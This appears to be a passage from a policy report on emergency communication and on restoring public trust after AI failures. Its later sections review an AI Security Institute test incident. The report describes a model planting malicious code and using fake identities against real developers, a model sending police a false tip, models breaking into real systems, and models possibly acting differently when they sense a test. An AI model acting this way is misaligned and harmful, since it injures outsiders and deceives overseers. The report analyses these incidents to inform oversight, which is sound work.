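Officials can make imitation harder by telling people in advance where genuine messages will appear, such as one web address and one radio station. In the UK, the website is a good place to start, because government department websites were the only source in Full Fact's poll that more people trusted than distrusted. But no single channel will have everyone's trust. According to PoliticsHome, 17% of people would not put their greatest trust in any of the institutions listed in the poll during a major national emergency.

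A tick beside a social media account is weaker evidence. In November 2022, soon after Twitter began selling ticks, a fake account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. In January 2024, someone took over the genuine account of the US financial regulator, the SEC, and posted a false announcement that moved the price of Bitcoin. Oh et al. propose that US communications and emergency agencies set up a protocol for verifying trusted sources. The protocol would help most if it made people compare two separate channels, because an attacker would then have to take over both.

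Provenance labels are meant to attach proof of a file's origin to the file itself. In the main system, called Content Credentials, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret digital key. A viewer's device recalculates the code and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the file since it was signed, the codes won't match. The label can show who signed a video and which tools they used, but not whether the speaker's claims are true.

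These labels often don't reach viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Labelling only some content can also mislead people. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

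In an emergency, labels are more promising for authenticating official messages than for catching fakes, because people who make fakes can leave the labels off. Labels would also help when someone calls a real video fake. Grok wrongly said that a Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, and its claim received two million views, according to The Independent. A signed original would have given journalists a quick way to confirm that the video was real.

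### Warning in advance and correcting afterwards

Prebunking means telling people about a falsehood before they encounter it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) recommends prebunking fakes that emergency managers can predict, such as fabricated official warnings and, before hurricane season, exaggerated damage footage.

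In a well-known example from early March 2022, Ukrainian officials warned that Russia might release a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later, hackers placed such a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website. Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own. Few people seem to have believed the fake, but the warning wasn't the only reason, because the fake was also badly made.

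Controlled studies have found small benefits from teaching people to spot manipulation. In a 2022 experiment, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short adverts about common manipulation tricks. When quizzed within a day, these users were about 5% better at recognising the tricks than people who had not seen the adverts. But a 2023 reanalysis of games designed to teach the same skills found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true or false. That suspicion could lead people to ignore a genuine alert in an emergency. It is safer to teach a narrow rule that anyone can apply, such as "we never send evacuation orders by private message".

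Officials can't predict every rumour, so they also have to correct some afterwards. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the Southport suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow", as Stockwell reports. The day after the attack, police said that the name circulating online was wrong, and two days later a judge allowed the media to publish the real one. The worst riots came that weekend. After the car ramming in Liverpool the following year, police described the suspect within hours, and no riots followed. The speed may not be the reason, because the Liverpool attack killed nobody, whereas three children died in Southport.

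AI may be able to help with corrections. About 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with DebunkBot, a chatbot that answered their particular arguments. Their confidence in the theory fell by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. This is a large effect for such research. But the bot could draw on years of settled evidence, and its users had volunteered to talk to it. It would be much less useful during an outage whose cause nobody knows.

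A correction also has to reach chatbots. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation when asked about false claims, even after it had published articles on those claims. Officials shouldn't assume that publishing a correction is enough. They could ask the main chatbots about the corrected claim every hour and report wrong answers to the companies.

### Agreements with platforms and AI companies

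Companies will respond to such reports faster if the recipients have been agreed beforehand. One precedent is the crisis network of 54 government agencies, technology companies and civil society groups that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) ran during the war in Ukraine. The EU has gone further, with a law that lets it require large platforms to adapt their recommendations and promote official information in a crisis. Platforms that sign a related code of conduct must also supply data when the European Commission asks. But EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, says crises affecting information are much more frequent and varied than the law's definition suggests. An AI outage that alarms millions of people might not qualify as a crisis under the law.

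The UK's arrangements are less settled. Full Fact recommends a national framework for "information incidents", with escalation thresholds. It also wants platforms, search engines and AI systems to have crisis plans that outsiders can test. In September 2026 Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" attacks by hostile states. Two months later its remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). If the centre deals only with hostile states, it will miss people like the operators of Channel3Now, who seem to have wanted advertising money.

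There is little evidence yet on whether such agreements reduce harm, but a tabletop exercise could at least show whether they work in practice. Organisers could publish a fake evacuation order on a closed test system and measure how long the companies take to answer, find the copies and direct users to the official page.

### The free-speech objection

In 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, called "misinformation" an ugly Soviet-era word and suggested that people who used it wanted to tell others what to think. Full Fact (2025) disagreed, arguing that fact-checking doesn't restrict debate. That is a fair defence of a charity that publishes its own findings, but it is less persuasive when a government asks a platform to remove or hide other people's posts, because the platform may fear the consequences of refusing.

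Governments are also sometimes wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, which health authorities considered false. It stopped three months later, as the US government reopened the question of the virus's origin. The same could easily happen in an AI emergency. In the invented payment outage described earlier, an engineer suspected the fraud-checking system a day before the finance ministry confirmed that it was at fault. If she had posted her suspicion online, officials might have called it unconfirmed and asked for it to be removed.

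One common reply is that authorities should act on behaviour instead of opinions. CREST's *Can sharing threat intelligence help prevent public unrest* argues that this avoids free-speech debates. A platform would remove a network of fake accounts whatever they were saying. That reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide which accounts are fake, and real people who post the same complaint at the same time can look like a coordinated campaign.

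A more useful question may be what the government can know. Officials may not know why payments have failed, but they know whether they have ordered an evacuation or whether a minister made a particular speech. They can therefore reasonably ask platforms to remove forged orders and imitations of officials, with exceptions for obvious satire and for news reports about the forgery. They should respond to theories about the cause with evidence, without asking platforms to remove the posts.

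Even this narrower power needs checks, because a minister could dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as a deepfake. The government could publish each request within a few days, with its reasons, and let the person who posted the material appeal to someone independent. The platform should keep a copy in case the recording turns out to be real.

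## What keeps or restores trust after a failure?

A genuine message can reach everyone and still have little effect if people don't trust the sender. This is common after a failure, because the failure has just given people a reason to doubt the organisation with the most to explain.

### What trust consists of

Trust depends on competence, honesty and shared interests, which Roger Mayer and colleagues (1995) called ability, integrity and benevolence. A patient who trusts the supplier of the dosing model believes that its engineers can find a fault, that the company will admit what they find, and that it cares about patients as well as sales.

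A bug may cast doubt only on the supplier's competence. If the supplier hid the bug, people will doubt its honesty too, and hiring better engineers won't fix that.

Confidence is simpler than trust, because it only means expecting things to go well. Most people ride in lifts with confidence and no idea who maintains them. An organisation can also raise confidence without making anything safer, as John Gummer tried to do when he offered his daughter a beefburger during the BSE crisis. It deserves trust only if it is competent and honest and acts in people's interests. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that societies should aim for more trust in the trustworthy, not more trust in general. If she is right, a fall in trust after a serious mistake may be healthy, and a ministry shouldn't judge its recovery only by how fast its poll ratings improve.

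### Why trust falls faster than it rises

For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 university students to imagine a large nuclear plant in their community. The students rated how much each of 45 invented news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, affected trust much more than good news, such as a year without problems. The only event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists to monitor the plant, with legal authority to shut it down.

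The students in Slovic's study were predicting their own reactions, and the events weren't equally important, since a cover-up is bigger news than an uneventful year. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) ran a similar test with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but the effect depended on what people already thought of the technology. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the imbalance was stronger for specific events than for general policies. Slovic's result is therefore a tendency and doesn't mean that trust can never recover.

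People are also partly right to lose trust faster after an accident than they gain it from a safe year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. A resident thinks the local operator is equally likely to be either. After one accident, the probability that it is careful falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 9%. After a year without an accident, it rises only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or 52%. After the accident, the operator would need about 24 safe years to bring the probability back to 50%.

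Companies can't wait 24 years, so they need to offer better evidence than the absence of accidents. Inspectors' findings and records of near misses build up much faster, and they show how the operator behaves on ordinary days.

Deception makes trust harder to restore. Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) had people play a game in which they passed money to a partner, who at first kept all of it. Trust largely recovered once the partner behaved well for several rounds, but if the partner had also lied, it never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise.

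### How much trust the US government starts with

The public may have little trust in a government even before it fails in an AI emergency. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 1,036 US adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August. The table shows the share who had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information on six subjects.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
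|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 26% | 18% |
| Health care | 26% | 16% |
| Jobs and unemployment | 25% | 15% |
| Elections and politics | 22% | 13% |
| Environment | 21% | 12% |
| Abortion | 21% | 11% |

The margin of error in 2026 was 4.1 percentage points. If the 2024 survey was about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than six points, and every drop in the table is at least eight points. But none of these subjects is an emergency, and someone who doubts the government's inflation figures may still follow its evacuation order.

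Trust also depends on who is in power. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026), an Associated Press story about the survey, reports that mistrust rose among Republicans under President Biden and fell after Donald Trump returned, while the opposite happened among Democrats. In the survey, 60% of Democrats had low trust in federal information about crime, compared with 32% of Republicans. These swings fit the idea that people look for shared interests as well as competence. They also show that trust can rise quickly, at least among a new president's supporters.

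A good apology after an AI failure wouldn't remove this divide, which is another reason for several people, including politicians from both parties, to give the same advice. An official chatbot is unlikely to work as a substitute, since only 9% of respondents were very or extremely confident that information from AI was reliable.

### Matching the response to the blame

Situational Crisis Communication Theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Coombs, is the best-known theory of what an organisation should say after a failure. Under this theory, the organisation should tell people in danger how to protect themselves and show concern for them before it defends its reputation. What it says next should depend on how responsible people think it is for the failure.

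| How people see the failure | Example | What Coombs recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is a victim too | Sabotage, a false rumour | Information and concern; denial if a rumour is false |
| An accident | An unexpected technical fault | Explain that nobody intended it or could fully control it |
| Preventable | Human error, a known risk that managers ignored | Apologise and compensate |

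An organisation with a bad reputation or a history of similar failures should move down a row, because people will blame it more.

AI failures can be difficult to place in the table. If a model does something nobody told it to do, its developer may call that an accident, while others may point out that the developer trained the model, knew it sometimes misbehaved and ran it anyway. An organisation that classifies its own failure has a reason to be lenient, so it is safer to accept responsibility for the decisions it made while investigators look into the rest of what happened.

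A 2016 meta-analysis by Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan found that an organisation's reputation was much more strongly related to how responsible people thought it was for the crisis than to whether its response matched Coombs's advice. Coombs and Sherry Holladay (2008) found that an apology protected a company's reputation no better than expressing sympathy or offering compensation.

Denying wrongdoing can restore trust better than apologising. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed people a video of a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. An apology repaired trust better when the accusation was of incompetence, but denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. Once evidence of guilt came out, though, applicants accused of dishonesty were trusted more if they had apologised. A company that expects its records to stay private therefore has an incentive to deny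 wrongdoing. Rules that require companies to keep records and let outsiders see them weaken that incentive.

Organisations tend to gain credibility by disclosing bad news before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found this in an experiment about a company crisis. People who found the company more credible also thought the crisis was less severe. That is good for the company, but would be bad for the public if the crisis was in fact severe.

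Hospitals provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group and can't separate the effect of honesty from that of compensation, but it gives little support to the common fear that admitting mistakes leads to many more lawsuits.

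### How the AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press for the code's approval. AISI had an unusual role because it was both the organisation that exposes dangerous behaviour and the one whose test had gone wrong.

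| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI | Noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and stopped the tests within about an hour |
| By 4 August | AISI | Told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and contacted other affected parties |
| 4 August | AISI | Published its first account |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Described changes to its own tests and training |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic | Published separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

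The model had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, so AISI took three days to notice and another week to tell the public. GitHub helped AISI remove what the model had left behind and alert the users it had contacted. A reader who had studied the technical report commented under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) that AISI also promptly brought in others, including the developers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US government's AI testing centre. AISI was right to tell the people affected before the press, because those people might have needed to protect themselves.

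AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed several facts that embarrassed the institute. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring caught the problem, because AISI had built nothing to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI said it had found no real-world harm, but that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

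Anthropic's first statement was less informative. It said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, but neither accepted nor denied responsibility (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The company was more direct by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers this incident and three others, blames poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: a tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

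The October reports covered the model's behaviour in more detail. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test for AISI in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

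Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model's unauthorised actions had affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better but explained it differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had merely realised they were being tested. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation, it was useful for readers to see both on the same day.

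Outsiders focused more on the failure than on AISI's candour about it. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Stokel-Walker described "a growing problem of control" in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, and The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. An honest account can't be expected to produce good headlines in its first week. It is more likely to help later, if nobody finds that AISI left out anything important.

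An organisation can be the first to disclose bad news only if it finds out before others do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic did come forward, but in the department's view the delay began when officers received the tip.

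### Who should investigate?

Anthropic's search for other incidents shows why a company's own inquiry may not be enough, even if the company is trying. In July it scanned roughly 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records for an outside review that had not yet begun, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses the mistake and describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

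Aviation separates investigators from the people they investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but neither runs nor regulates airlines. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, who help establish the facts but don't write the conclusions.

| | Company's own inquiry | METR's reviews by agreement | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company | The company and METR | The board, under federal law |
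| Access to evidence | Whatever the company collects | Whatever the agreement allows | Legal power to demand records and testimony |
| Who can block publication | The company | Depends on the agreement | Nobody outside the board |

Independence also matters after the investigation. Following the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, the NTSB issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* presented the resulting bill as addressing all 50. In a letter, the NTSB refused to support the bill because it was "not fully responsive" to the recommendations. The committees later revised the text with the board's help. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it can make false claims of adoption harder to sustain.

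METR's arrangements are weaker, though they have produced real criticism. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face hack. Two METR staff and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Six days is short for an incident involving about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The same account reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they couldn't rely on an AI system's records the way crash investigators rely on a flight recorder.

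METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a reviewer who relies on voluntary access can still criticize the company. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For a later review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously, even if the company never uses it.

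In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-like access to its internal systems. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that this raised questions about independence. More access should make METR's findings better informed, but METR, like AISI, may have to criticise a company whose goodwill it needs. In the separate investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic let METR see a wide range of records and speak to staff about confidential matters, initially for eight weeks.

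Several proposals would have outsiders investigate or review failures. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal investigative agency in September. During the November outages, members of Congress from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

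The US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board examined how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. Microsoft had published a likely explanation that it could not support, and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. But the board could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A similar board for AI failures would need the legal power to compel evidence, and members whom a minister can't easily remove.

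An AI accident investigator would also need a way to get candid evidence. Hoefer points out that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages, while letting victims use the underlying facts. The same rule could work for AI, as long as companies couldn't make a damaging fact secret by handing it to the investigators.

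### Trust-building or image management?

Nearly all the advice in this section could help an organisation that only wants to look better. Coombs's theory comes from research on protecting reputations. A company could disclose first to make a failure seem smaller, apologise because audiences respond well to apologies, and invite a reviewer whose access it controls. The AI companies' private rehearsals of a public backlash reportedly focused on Congress, which gives some grounds for suspecting that they only want to look better.

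Anthropic's August account shows how hard it can be to tell candour from promotion. The company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks. It also said its investment in checking those tasks may have prevented worse incidents. It had some evidence, because a model it deliberately trained on flawed tasks behaved much worse in simulations. But Anthropic designed and ran that experiment itself, and a reader can't easily tell what it chose not to try.

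Sincerity is difficult to judge from outside, so it is more useful to ask what the organisation would lose if the facts were bad. Unlike a promise to "learn lessons", a promise to publish a particular figure every month exposes the organisation to such a loss, if outsiders can check the figure and the organisation made the promise before knowing what it would be. AISI has committed to monitoring tests as they run and to justifying internet access each time. It wants METR to review the incident independently, and both commitments are specific enough for METR to check.

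To bring the dosing model back after its failure, the health ministry could have pharmacists recheck a random sample of doses, publish the error rate each month for a year, and let a panel of patients and doctors suspend the model if the rate passed a limit agreed beforehand. Poor early results might lower trust, but the plan would still be working properly, because the model would not yet deserve that trust. An advertising campaign might well raise confidence in surveys even if the model had not improved.
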